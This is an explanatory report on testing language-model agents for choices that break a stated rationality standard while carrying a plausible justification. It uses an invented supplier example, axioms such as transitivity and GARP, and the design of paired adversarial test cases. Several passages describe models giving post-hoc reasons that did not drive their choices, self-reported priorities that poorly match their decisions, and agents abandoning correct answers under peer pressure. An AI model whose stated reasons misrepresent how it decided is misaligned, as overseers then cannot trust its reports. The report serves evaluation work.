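# Detecting and reducing plausible but irrational choices by language models

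## What a plausible but irrational choice is

A large language model is a program that continues a text one piece at a time, using probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. Developers build these models into agents, which are systems that act on a model's output, and use them to make choices such as which supplier to order from, which diagnosis to record, or which genes to study first. The model returns an option, usually with a few sentences of justification. Sometimes the option is poor by the task's own measure, but the justification still reads well.

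A plausible but irrational choice breaks the task's rationality standard but comes with a reason that looks sound. The rationality standard is the explicit rule for judging the choice, such as lowest expected cost. A reviewer who checks only the stated reason will let the choice through. Careful readers usually catch a bad choice when its reason is also bad, and a clumsy reason does little harm if the choice is good.

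In this report, a choice is irrational if it breaks a written rule that was fixed before the model answered. The rule may be a quantity to minimise or a set of formal axioms. Anyone can check a choice against it without a theory of what went on inside the model. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a broader idea of rationality, "the quality of being guided by reasons or being reasonable", which is hard to apply to a language model because its reasons come out in the same stream of text as its choices.

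### A constructed case: three suppliers

This example and its figures are invented. An agent must order a batch of parts at the lowest expected cost, and a late delivery costs the company 50,000. The expected cost of using a supplier is its price plus 50,000 times the probability that it delivers late.

| Supplier | Price | Risk of delay | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 2% | 101,000 |
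| B | 96,000 | 20% | 106,000 |
| C | 99,000 | 10% | 104,000 |

Supplier B also has the best customer rating, which is not one of the task's criteria. Over many runs with identical input, the model picks B 60% of the time and A 40%. When it picks B, it cites B's low price.

B is the flawed option, which the standard rules out but the model tends to choose. The model's reason is true, and stronger than it first looks, because B costs 4,000 less than A whether both deliver on time or both deliver late. But the reason omits that B is late ten times as often. The extra 18 percentage points of risk add 9,000 to the expected cost of an order, while B saves only 4,000, so B costs 5,000 more than A on average. If a delay cost less than about 22,200, B would be the right choice and the same reason would be a good one, so a reader can't judge the reason without redoing the calculation.

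### What the failure is not

Suppose the agent had read a faulty delivery record and put B's risk at 2%. B's expected cost would then be 97,000, and choosing B would follow the standard. The mistake would be factual, and a better figure would fix it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, also separate inaccurate beliefs from irrational choices in medical diagnosis, since a decision maker can hold inaccurate beliefs in good faith. They asked models for the probability of a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis, then tested whether the two answers were consistent. The answers were not fully consistent in any of the sixteen pairings of model and dataset, though the inconsistency was often mild. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports greater consistency when models decided whether to accept contracts. The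 models based their decisions quite consistently on a cut-off in their own estimated chance of success. If such a model accepts bad contracts, its estimates are the first thing to check.

Changing answers between runs is not irrational in itself either. If A and B had the same expected cost, a model that alternated between them would break no rule. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) identify two such causes of varying answers. One is ambiguity, where the question has several readings, and the other is indifference, where the model has no preference but must still answer. They wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both and asked every model each question 20 times. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic held on average about 1.06 incompatible positions per question. Graham and colleagues stress that the method detects only glaring contradictions, so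 the low figure does not prove these models coherent. It does suggest that some of the inconsistency in earlier reports came from the questions. Neither cause applies to the supplier case, since the rule has one reading and A leads the next best option by 3,000.

An unusual but consistent preference is harder to distinguish from an irrational choice. A buyer who wants the smallest bill in the worst case will always choose B, because a late B costs 146,000 and a late A costs 150,000. That goal may be unwise, but it is coherent, and choosing B would not violate any standard if the task had left the goal open. Here the task specifies the goal, so B is wrong. The remaining question is whether the model pursued some other goal or failed to pursue the given one.

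Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, base their analysis on that distinction. They measure the failure to pursue the given goal as the difference in expected utility between a fully rational strategy and the model's actual strategy. In the supplier case, the model's mix of choices costs 0.6 × 106,000 + 0.4 × 101,000 = 104,000 on average, so the gap is 3,000 per order. Qian and He found such gaps across models and benchmarks, and training on the intended values reduced the gaps but did not close them. However, on mathematics and coding problems they set the rational strategy at a perfect score, so failing a problem beyond the model's ability also counts as irrationality. This objection has little force in the supplier case because the arithmetic is simple.

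### How a model produces a choice and a reason

The small pieces of text are tokens: words or parts of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws one token at random in proportion to them. This draw is sampling. The new token joins the text, and the next step begins. For a prompt x and an output z made of tokens z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of the whole output is the product of the steps:

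P(z | x) = P(z₁ | x) × P(z₂ | x, z₁) × P(z₃ | x, z₁, z₂) × …

A setting called temperature controls how random each draw is. The program divides the scores by the temperature before it applies softmax, so a low temperature favours the leading token and a high one evens out the odds. Suppose the model in the supplier case answers with a single letter, and at temperature 1 the odds of B against A are 60 to 40, or 1.5. At temperature 0.5 the odds are squared to 2.25, and B's share rises to 69%. At temperature 0 the program always takes the leading token, so a user who chose that setting to get dependable answers would get the flawed option, B, every time.

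Some variation remains even at temperature 0. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) attributes it to hardware factors such as the way graphics processors run many operations at once. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that when the same prompt was repeated exactly, about 24% of outputs were distinct for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Those figures count differences in text, and two differently worded answers can name the same option. Some models, such as GPT-5, have no adjustable temperature, and *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 rejects the setting on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. The Bedrock interface in that study also accepts no seed, the number that would make random draws repeatable. Repeating the question is the only way to learn how stable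 a choice is on such a system.

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can help because the model generates its answer from text that includes them. For example, a model that has just written that B comes to 106,000 and A to 101,000 should be less likely to name B as its answer.

However, the written reason may not have caused the choice. If the model names its option first, it writes the reason as a continuation of text that already contains its answer. Even if the reason comes first, the model may already have settled on an option. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term post-hoc reasoning for cases where the answer is fixed before the chain of thought begins. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also describes models reaching conclusions early and justifying them afterwards.

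*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) gives an example from a multiple-choice test. The prompt supplies no logical link between meat prices and grain, vegetables or cooking oil. In its chain of thought, the model ignores this gap and praises option B for "elegantly connecting the hidden variables". A reader in a hurry would probably accept that. In the supplier case, either the low price or the customer rating may have tipped the model towards B, and the sentence about price would read the same either way. This is a practical worry because Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found that the attribute a model named as most important matched the one that best explained its choices only 61% of the time.

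### Three sources of failure

A flawed choice can come from variation between runs, a consistent bias towards one option, or the influence of other agents' answers. A check that detects one of these causes can miss another.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure variation and pull. It splits a model's error on a question into bias, the tendency to pick one particular wrong answer, and variance, the scatter between runs. One version of the split uses squared differences. In the supplier case, each run can be written as a list with 1 for the chosen supplier and 0 for the others. The correct list is (1, 0, 0), and the model's average over runs is (0.4, 0.6, 0). The bias part is the squared distance between those two lists, 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. The variance part is the average squared distance between single runs and the model's average, which is 0.48.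 So bias makes up 60% of the error and variance 40%. A model that picked B every time would have no variance but a larger total error.

Hägele and colleagues found that the share of variance grew as models reasoned longer. On the hardest questions, it also tended to grow with model size, though the trend was noisy. Graham and colleagues dispute the finding on size because, in their analysis of the same raw data, most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend. Whatever the trend, the split is still useful for describing a single case.

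Noise around a correct calculation could not produce the pattern of supplier choices. Yamin and colleagues treat noise as a random amount added to the value of each action before the agent picks the highest. If the noise has the same distribution for all three suppliers, the model should still pick A most often and C more often than B. Instead it picks B most often and never picks C, so something about B makes the model more likely to choose it.

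In the extreme case, the pull produces the same choice every time, so there is no variation to notice. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a fixed table of gene statistics and asked each model ten times for the top 20 among borderline candidates. Each model returned the same set in every run. Gemini's set matched the statistical reference exactly. On a scale of overlap with the reference from 0 to 1, GPT-5.2's set scored 0.14 and Claude's scored 0. This is a single dataset, but it shows that a model can repeat its answer exactly and still be far from correct.

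In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call the general pattern a self-consistent error, meaning that the model gives the same wrong answer, though perhaps in different words, in fifteen random samples and in its top-probability answer. In the Qwen and Llama families, inconsistent errors fell sharply as models grew, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. The study used trivia and science questions rather than decisions. If the pattern carries over to decisions, self-consistent errors will make up a growing share of the mistakes that remain. A consistent bias can also be unrelated to an option's merits. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models increasingly favoured options early in the list as the list grew longer, and that reversing the index labels did not remove the effect.

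A model that would choose well alone can choose badly after seeing other agents' answers. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) answer a question, read answers from six simulated peers, and answer again. The models abandoned a correct answer in 15.6% of cases when the peers were divided, and in 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found a much lower rate of 13.3% across twelve open-weight models facing seven unanimous wrong peers, and 6.7% when the models reasoned step by step. The two experiments had different set-ups and used different models. Buyers of a multi-agent system would have to test their own agents, because rates vary widely between models: with unanimous wrong peers, they ranged from 18.4% to 95.5%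 in the experiment by Qu and colleagues.

An agent's reasons can sound better as its answer gets worse. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an exchange about whether spiders approach people. One agent started with the right answer at a confidence of 0.63. Three rounds later it gave the wrong answer at 0.80, with an explanation that had gained credibility mainly through repetition. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that voting carries the same danger if agents can see each other's votes. If the purchasing agent had read several messages in favour of B before it chose, its final answer and its remark about the low price would look the same as if they came from its own leaning. Telling these two causes apart would require a record of what the agent answered before it read the messages.

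### Which check reaches which source

| When | Method | Source of failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Before a decision | Adversarial test cases: decisions built to expose a particular flaw | A stable pull; influence from other agents, if the case includes their answers |
| During | Repeated sampling: one model answers the same question many times | Variation between runs, but not a pull that returns in every run |
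| During | Prompt ensemble: the same decision in different words | A pull that depends on wording or order |
| During | Panel: several different models answer separately | A pull that the models do not share |
| During | Discussion among models | Influence from other agents, if the system records every first answer; discussion can also cause it |
| After | Counterfactual replay: a recorded decision runs again with one fact changed | A pull that depends on the changed fact; influence from other agents, if that fact is another agent's answer |

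## Deciding what counts as irrational in the task

The standard a tester can use to judge whether a choice is irrational depends on what the tester knows. In the supplier case, the buyer stated a goal and supplied every number needed to apply it. Many tasks provide less information. A buyer may know which qualities matter but not how much each one matters, and a request for moral advice may have no agreed answer.

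### Four standards and what each needs

The table runs from the strongest standard, whose verdicts leave little to dispute, to the weakest.

| Standard | Information needed | Verdict on choosing supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Known correct answer | An answer key for each case | Wrong, if the key names A |
| No dominated choice | The attributes that matter, and which direction is better for each | Acceptable, since B has the lowest price |
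| Highest expected value | The possible outcomes, their probabilities, and the value of each under the stated goals | Wrong, since B costs 5,000 more than A on average |
| Consistency | Several choices by the same model from related menus | None from a single choice |

An answer key can determine whether a choice is irrational, but someone has to produce the key independently of the model. New decisions usually have no key, so this standard mostly suits past or invented cases.

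A dominated option is a bad choice however much weight the buyer gives to price or punctuality, so unusual priorities can't justify it. But this standard rules out few choices. Each cheaper supplier in the example is also more often late, so no supplier dominates another and choosing B doesn't count as irrational. The tester must also decide whether more or less of each attribute is better. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investment portfolios and counted a portfolio as dominant if it had a higher expected return and a lower risk. They point out that rationality alone does not require this ranking, because a coherent risk-seeker may prefer the riskier portfolio.

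An expected value calculation identifies B as an error, but it relies on figures that people can dispute. Suppose the buyer only knows that a delay costs between 20,000 and 50,000. B is the best choice at the low end and A at the high end, so neither is clearly an error. C is an error because no cost of delay makes it the cheapest. A tester with uncertain figures can therefore write down the range and count a choice as irrational only if it is never the best within that range.

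A tester can check for consistency without knowing the goal, by collecting several choices and seeing whether any single set of preferences could explain them all. Consistency is the only standard available when the task doesn't specify a goal, and it is a useful extra check when it does.

### Transitivity, and why changing answers do not disprove it

Transitivity requires that if a model prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. If its preferences run in a circle, no ranking can describe them. A trader could also charge a small fee for each swap around the circle and leave the model's owner with the original option and less money. Economists call this a money pump.

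Since language models answer with probabilities, a tester needs a version of the rule for probabilities. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, use two. Write P(A, B) for the probability that the model picks A when only A and B are on offer. Weak stochastic transitivity is a rule about majorities:

If P(A, B) ≥ ½ and P(B, C) ≥ ½, then P(A, C) ≥ ½.

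The mixture model instead supposes that the model draws a complete ranking at random in each run and follows it. For menus of up to five options, a set of choice probabilities fits this description exactly when every three options satisfy

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

Two invented cases show why a circle in a model's choices proves little. Suppose a model ranks A above B above C but slips at random in 20% of its answers. Asked once about each pair, it will produce a circle 16% of the time, although its ranking never changes. Now suppose another model uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often. It prefers A to B in two thirds of runs, and likewise B to C and C to A. These majority preferences form a circle, which violates weak stochastic transitivity, but the model follows a proper ranking in every run and so satisfies the mixture condition.

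The tester therefore has to estimate the probabilities before judging them, by repeating each question or by reading the token probabilities if the provider reveals them. The tester's choice of rule also matters. The second model's shifting rankings pass the mixture test, but they are still a fault in a purchasing agent that should apply one fixed goal. They may be acceptable for open questions of taste or morals.

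### What may change when the menu grows

Two further rules concern the effect of adding an option. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever else is on the menu. Regularity requires that adding an option never raises another option's share:

P(B from the larger menu) ≤ P(B from the smaller menu).

In the supplier case, the model picked B 60% of the time and A 40%, so the odds of B against A were 1.5. Suppose supplier D now offers the parts for 97,000 with a 25% risk of delay. D is a decoy for B because B is cheaper and less likely to be late, whereas A and C are less likely to be late than D but cost more. If the shares become 60% for B, 30% for A and 10% for D, the odds of B against A rise to 2. Independence fails, but regularity holds because neither A nor B gained share. If the shares instead become 72% for B, 24% for A and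 4% for D, both rules fail, because the odds rise to 3 and adding a worse offer has increased B's share.

Independence is the stricter rule, because if the odds between existing options stay fixed, a new option reduces all their shares in proportion and none can rise. It is too strict for some sets of options. Suppose the new option is a second branch of B with the same price and record. A model that treats the branches as equal will split B's 60% between them, which halves the odds of the original B against A without any error in reasoning. Buchanan and Foster avoid this problem by adding only portfolios that both existing options dominate.

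Their score for this rule is 2 / (1 + r), where r is the factor by which the odds have changed. The score is 1 if the odds are unchanged and 0.67 if they double. It can fall well before the model's top choice changes, so it detects a weakening preference that a count of final choices would miss.

Regularity, the rule that adding an option should not raise the share of choices going to an existing one, is easier to defend as a general standard. Suppose a model draws a ranking of the options in each run and picks the top one. A new option either takes first place in that ranking or leaves the old winner there, so adding it cannot raise option B's share. If B's share does rise, no mixture of fixed rankings can explain the model's choices. Song and colleagues identified regularity as a property that researchers had yet to examine in AI systems.

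### Measuring incoherent probabilities

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) sets out ways to measure the size of a violation, which a pass-or-fail test doesn't do. The measures are zero when some coherent set of beliefs or preferences explains the answers, and they grow as the answers depart from any such set. They need no answer key, and Andrews also proposes using them as training penalties.

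The measure for probabilities treats each stated probability as a price at which the model must buy or sell a bet. The probabilities are incoherent if someone can combine these bets into a Dutch book, a set of bets on which the model loses whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved that this is possible exactly when no probability distribution fits the stated probabilities.

Suppose the model states probabilities p₁ to pₙ for n events. A bettor places a stake bᵢ on each event, and a negative stake means betting against it. The bettor's profit in a given state of the world is

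Σ bᵢ × (1 if event i happens, otherwise 0, minus pᵢ).

The sure-loss measure L is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee in every state when the absolute values of the stakes sum to at most 1. Finding L is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and, when asked separately, 0.6 to no rain. The bettor stakes −0.5 on each. If it rains, the profit is −0.5 × (1 − 0.6) − 0.5 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1. If it stays dry, the two terms swap and the profit is again 0.1. No other stakes guarantee more. The profits in the two states always add up to −0.2 × (b₁ + b₂), which is at most 0.2, so the smaller profit can't exceed 0.1. L is therefore 0.1 per unit staked. This is as if the model paid 0.60 for each of two tickets, exactly one of which will pay out 1.00.

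The tester writes events whose logical relations are known in advance, such as an event and its opposite, or one event that includes another. The model gives a probability for each event, and the program checks all the probabilities together. Andrews advises keeping the model in one role throughout a batch, such as a weather forecaster, because answers given in different roles need not agree. The batch should also include several wordings of the same event, so that a probability that changes with the wording counts as a violation.

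### Measuring incoherent preferences

To test a model's preferences, the tester gives it a budget and a list of prices, asks how much of each good it would buy, and then repeats the question with other prices. If the model buys one bundle when it could have afforded another, it has revealed a preference for the bundle it bought. Preferences revealed in several choices can form a chain, such as A over B and B over C.

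The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, forbids contradictions in these chains. If bundle 1 is revealed preferred to bundle 2, directly or through a chain, then bundle 1 must cost at least the full budget at the prices the model faced when it bought bundle 2. Otherwise the model could have bought the bundle it prefers and had money left over. Sydney Afriat proved that choices satisfy GARP exactly when they maximise some well-behaved utility function, in which more of a good is always better.

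Take two purchases, each on a budget of 10:

| Purchase | Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 2 + 8 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 8 + 2 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

In each case, the model could have bought the other bundle and had 2 left over. Purchase 1 therefore reveals a preference for the first bundle over the second, and purchase 2 reveals the reverse, so the two choices together violate GARP.

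The Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI) measures how badly a model's choices violate GARP. The tester multiplies every budget by a factor e between 0 and 1, so a comparison counts only if the rejected bundle cost no more than e times the amount spent. The CCEI is the upper limit of the e values at which the contradictions disappear. Here each rejected bundle cost 8 when the model spent 10, so both comparisons drop out once e is below 0.8, and the CCEI is 0.8. Choices that satisfy GARP score 1.

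Andrews notes that economists have raised concerns about common interpretations of the index, so a value of 0.8 may not mean that the model wasted a fifth of its budget. If a rejected bundle costs exactly the whole budget, the smallest reduction in e removes the comparison, so the index can equal 1 even though GARP fails. Drawing the prices at random from a continuous range makes such ties extremely unlikely, provided that the model always spends its full budget.

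Andrews describes an early use of the index, in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budget tasks on risk, time, sharing and food in 2023. The model's average CCEI was above 0.997 in every domain, higher than that of human subjects in comparable experiments. The tasks had only two goods and fairly few budgets. Tasks with more of either would give a model more chances to make inconsistent choices, and they are easy to generate.

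### Whether choices fit the model's own probabilities

A model can give coherent probabilities and show coherent preferences but fail to combine them when it acts. Andrews describes a joint test based on investment choices but found no published application of it to language models. The closest evidence is from diagnosis experiments by Yamin and colleagues, which paired each stated probability with a decision.

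The four tasks covered structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. Each task had 200 cases with five repetitions. The models tested were GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning effort), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. A model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Nobody told the models how serious each error was, so the tests for irrationality had to work for any level of seriousness.

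One test checks whether the stated probability contains everything about the patient's true condition that influenced the decision. If a model gives a group of patients the same 30% chance of disease but diagnoses it more often in those who turn out to be ill, its decisions reflect information that the 30% left out. Yamin and colleagues trained a separate program to predict the model's decision from its stated probability, then added the true outcome as an input. This improved the program's predictions by anywhere from nothing to about 23%. In 12 of the 16 pairings of model and task, a significant improvement remained even when the program also had the patient's recorded evidence.

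A further test checks that the odds of a positive against a negative diagnosis never fall as the stated probability of disease rises. Only Llama on diabetes broke this rule significantly. When the comparison involved deferral, the rule was broken in eight of the sixteen pairings, though never for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. This suggests that the models handle "not sure" less consistently than yes and no. Passing such tests is weak evidence, however. Yamin and colleagues point out that an agent that acts at random and reports random probabilities would pass the first test.

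In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a statistical model of choice with random noise to infer the losses, or penalties for each outcome, that best explained each language model's decisions. They then counted how often the decision had the lowest expected loss given the stated probability. In an invented example, a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed disease 5 and a deferral 0.3. If the probability of disease is p, a positive diagnosis has an expected loss of 1 − p and a negative one 5p, so deferral has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.06 and 0.7. A language model that gives a probability of 50% and diagnoses disease is not acting on those losses.

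| Model | Match using costs the model reported | Match using costs inferred from its choices | Match using inferred costs, with its own probability added to the decision prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The self-reports are poor guides to how a model decides. Guessing at random among three actions would match a third of decisions, and the costs that GPT-5 reported with minimal reasoning matched fewer. A tester who judges a model's choices by the priorities it reports may therefore be applying a standard the model never followed.

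The middle column should be read with some caution because the researchers fitted the costs to the same decisions that the costs then had to explain, which makes a match more likely. Some models also deferred almost every time in certain settings, which makes them easy to describe as consistent. The last column is more useful in practice. When the prompt for the decision included the probability that the model had stated earlier, the match improved for every model. But the inferred costs also changed and the models became less inclined to defer, so adding the probability changed their decision policy as well as their arithmetic.

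### How far current models comply

Models that generate reasoning before they answer follow the classical axioms more closely. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested four axioms that together guarantee that some expected utility explains the choices:

- Completeness: the model can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: its preferences contain no circles.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
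- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery does not reverse their order. (This is a different rule from independence of irrelevant alternatives.)

Models with extended reasoning satisfied the axioms more often than models without it, across several model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements and are unsuitable for economic settings.

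Buchanan and Foster got quite different results in a narrower task. Their twelve models answered with a single token and no reasoning, yet had perfect or near-perfect scores on dominance, transitivity and continuity. The models did poorly when changes that should not matter were made, namely moving an option in the list or adding a dominated portfolio. These changes affected how strongly the models preferred an option but rarely the order of their preferences, so they altered the choice only when two options were close. The dominance score is lenient. A model passes if it is more likely to pick the better portfolio than the worse one, so it could pick the worse one in 49% of runs and still have a perfect score.

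Moral choices look less orderly. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models to say, without reasoning first, which of two wrongs was worse. The wrongs came from seven categories, such as physical harm and disloyalty. The 21 pairs of categories appeared at six levels of severity and in two orders, which made 60 sets of choices across the models. Weak stochastic transitivity held in 36 sets and the mixture model in 13. Only eight sets followed one ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2.

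These results conflict less than they seem to. Buchanan and Foster's task describes each portfolio with two numbers, while the moral scenarios give no guidance on how to trade loyalty against harm. The scoring also differs, because Wasson and colleagues failed a whole set if any of its 35 triples broke the rule. If the triples were independent, which they are not, a 98.5% pass rate for each triple would give a pass rate of about 60% for sets. Passing 36 of 60 sets is also well above chance. Song and colleagues calculate that only 12% of all possible probability patterns over five options satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, and the share shrinks as options are added. In their own older experiment, with 60,000 choices between gambles by Llama 2 and 3, they found substantial evidence against transitivity in 11 of 600 analyses.

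Averaging can hide the failures. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's answers over severity and order, four of the five models satisfied both transitivity rules and produced similar rankings. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets of conditions. Because an average may suggest a stable preference that the model never showed, a tester should check each set before combining them.

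Extended reasoning does not always help either. In the second clinical study, GPT-5's decisions matched its inferred costs less often with high reasoning effort than with minimal effort, except when the prompt supplied a probability. Andrews also cites Paleka and colleagues, who found substantial incoherence in the forecasts of models with extended reasoning. The advantage that Tak and colleagues report comes from questions about preferences between options, and may not extend to tasks where the model must first estimate the odds itself.

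### Coherent and still wrong

A model that picks B from every menu that contains it can satisfy transitivity, regularity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, and still miss the lowest expected cost on every order where A is available. Andrews points out that a model can satisfy every axiom of expected utility even if its beliefs and goals are both terrible. For example, a forecaster that gives a 99% chance of rain and a 1% chance of dry weather every day in a desert has a sure loss of zero, because the two probabilities add up to 100%.

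In one such case, Tak and colleagues gave Qwen3, a small reasoning model, prompts that told it to act as if it felt some emotion. Its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly. But when the prompt was for fear, it refused almost every gamble in the tested range, including those with a much higher expected value than the safe payment. A consistency check would have given little sign that the model had stopped pursuing expected value.

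*Choice via AI* (2026), a theoretical paper by Kops and Tsakas, separates the requirements that this objection treats as one. They model an AI as a function that recommends one option from each menu but may misread what is on the menu. They derive separate conditions for three properties: the AI recommends only options the person can actually choose, its recommendations match the person's preferences, and its recommendations are consistent with one another. For example, a purchasing agent could rank suppliers correctly and still recommend one that has closed. Their model is deterministic, so it does not yet cover an agent whose answers vary between runs.

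The objection limits what passing a consistency test can prove, but failing one is still informative. If a model's probabilities allow a Dutch book, no state of the world makes them right, and if its purchases break GARP, no stable goal of the kind Afriat's theorem covers explains them. The tester can detect either failure without an answer key. Coherence may also be related to accuracy. According to Andrews, Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. That finding concerns probabilities, however, and a model could still consistently prefer the wrong supplier.

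## Building test cases that expose a flawed choice

A tester can use a rationality standard to judge any choice a model makes, but the decisions the model gets wrong may seldom come up in ordinary work. Adversarial test cases are written to present those decisions. Each case is usually a pair of versions of the same decision that differ in a single feature. If that feature is irrelevant to the goal, the model should pick each option as often in one version as in the other. The tester can find a fault by comparing how often the model picks each option, without relying on its stated reasons.

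### The paired design

Supplier D, the decoy from the previous section, offers the parts for 97,000 with a 25% risk of delay, and only B dominates it. To find out whether D affects the purchasing agent, a tester would take these steps:

1. Name the suspected flaw. Here it is that an inferior copy of B makes B look better.
2. Write a base case with a defensible answer. The three original suppliers will do, because A has the lowest expected cost by 3,000.
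3. Change one feature. The second version adds D and leaves every other word alone.
4. Shuffle the options. Each supplier should appear in each position equally often, or a preference for the top of the list could pass for a decoy effect.
5. Run both versions many times, each time in a fresh conversation, so that no answer influences the next.
6. Compare B's share in the two versions and put an interval around the difference.

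In the earlier example, adding the decoy D raised B's share from 60% to 72%. It also raised the buyer's expected cost per order by 940, from 104,000 to 104,940, even though the agent picked D only 4% of the time.

A test can't expose an irrational choice if the shopper states no goal. In Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog*, three Claude models received the same 20 coffee products 50 times each, with no request beyond "coffee beans". Opus 5 chose a medium roast in 48 runs, and the other two favoured a dark roast with more reviews. These results show that the models' preferences differ, but neither coffee is wrong.

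A longer menu might also change the agent's behaviour for reasons unrelated to decoys. The tester can check by adding a different fourth supplier, at 101,000 with a 4% risk of delay, which only A dominates. If D raises B's share and this supplier raises A's, the decoy effect is the likely explanation. If both raise B's share, the length of the menu is the more likely explanation.

Some test cases should change the prompt in a way that alters the correct choice, because an agent that always picks B will pass every test in which the answer should stay the same. For example, if the cost of a delay drops from 50,000 to 10,000, well below the break-even point of about 22,200, B becomes the correct choice. An agent that picks B in 60% of runs both before and after this change is probably ignoring the cost of delay.

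### How many runs a comparison needs

If B's share is p₁ in n₁ runs of the base case and p₂ in n₂ runs of the changed case, the 95% interval for the difference is approximately

p₂ − p₁ ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

With 200 runs per version, the decoy effect is 12 points plus or minus 9. With 50 runs per version, the margin would be 18 points, so the interval would include zero and the tester could not tell the effect from luck. If the true effect is 12 points, 200 runs per version will produce an interval above zero only about 72% of the time. About 240 runs per version would raise that to 80%.

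All these runs concern one decision about one batch of parts. To support a claim about decoys in general, the tester needs many base cases with different goods and figures, and the sample size is then the number of cases. The tester averages the change in share across the cases. For m cases whose changes have a standard deviation of s, the interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 × s/√m. Forty cases with an average change of 5 points and a standard deviation of 20 points give an interval of 5 plus or minus 6 points, even if each case had 200 runs.

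Testing for many flaws also produces false alarms. If a sound model takes seven independent tests, the chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero is 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%. A tester can correct for this by widening every interval, but the decoy result at 200 runs would then be 12 plus or minus 13, which includes zero. Repeating only the tests whose intervals excluded zero, with fresh runs, usually takes fewer runs.

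### What each kind of test detects

| Test | Change to the supplier case | Flaw it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | Move B from last place to first | The model favours a position in the list |
| Decoy | Add D, which only B dominates | An inferior copy makes B more attractive |
| Gain and loss wording | Write "on time 80% of the time" instead of "late 20% of the time", and likewise for A and C | The wording changes how much weight the model gives to delay |
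| Anchor | Mention that an unrelated order cost 90,000 | An irrelevant number pulls the choice towards nearby prices |
| Choosing against pricing | Ask, in a separate conversation, what total cost to budget for each supplier | The model weighs price and delay differently when it chooses and when it estimates |
| Misleading hint | Add that a colleague likes B | The model follows a suggestion against the figures |
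| Bait | Add an unknown supplier at 20,000 with no risk of delay | The model accepts figures that are too good to be true |

Order is the cheapest feature to test, and it often matters. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed shopping agents a mock web shop with eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions and randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and labels. They then fitted a conditional logit model, which gives each product a score U, a weighted sum of its features, and sets its chance of selection to

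exp(U) / (sum of exp(U) over all eight products).

Claude Sonnet 4's weight on the top row was 1.224, so it was exp(1.224), or 3.4, times as likely to choose a product there as an identical product in the same column of the bottom row. Given eight identical products, it would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and the one in the second column of the top row 27% of the time. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. A tester therefore has to repeat the order test after every model update.

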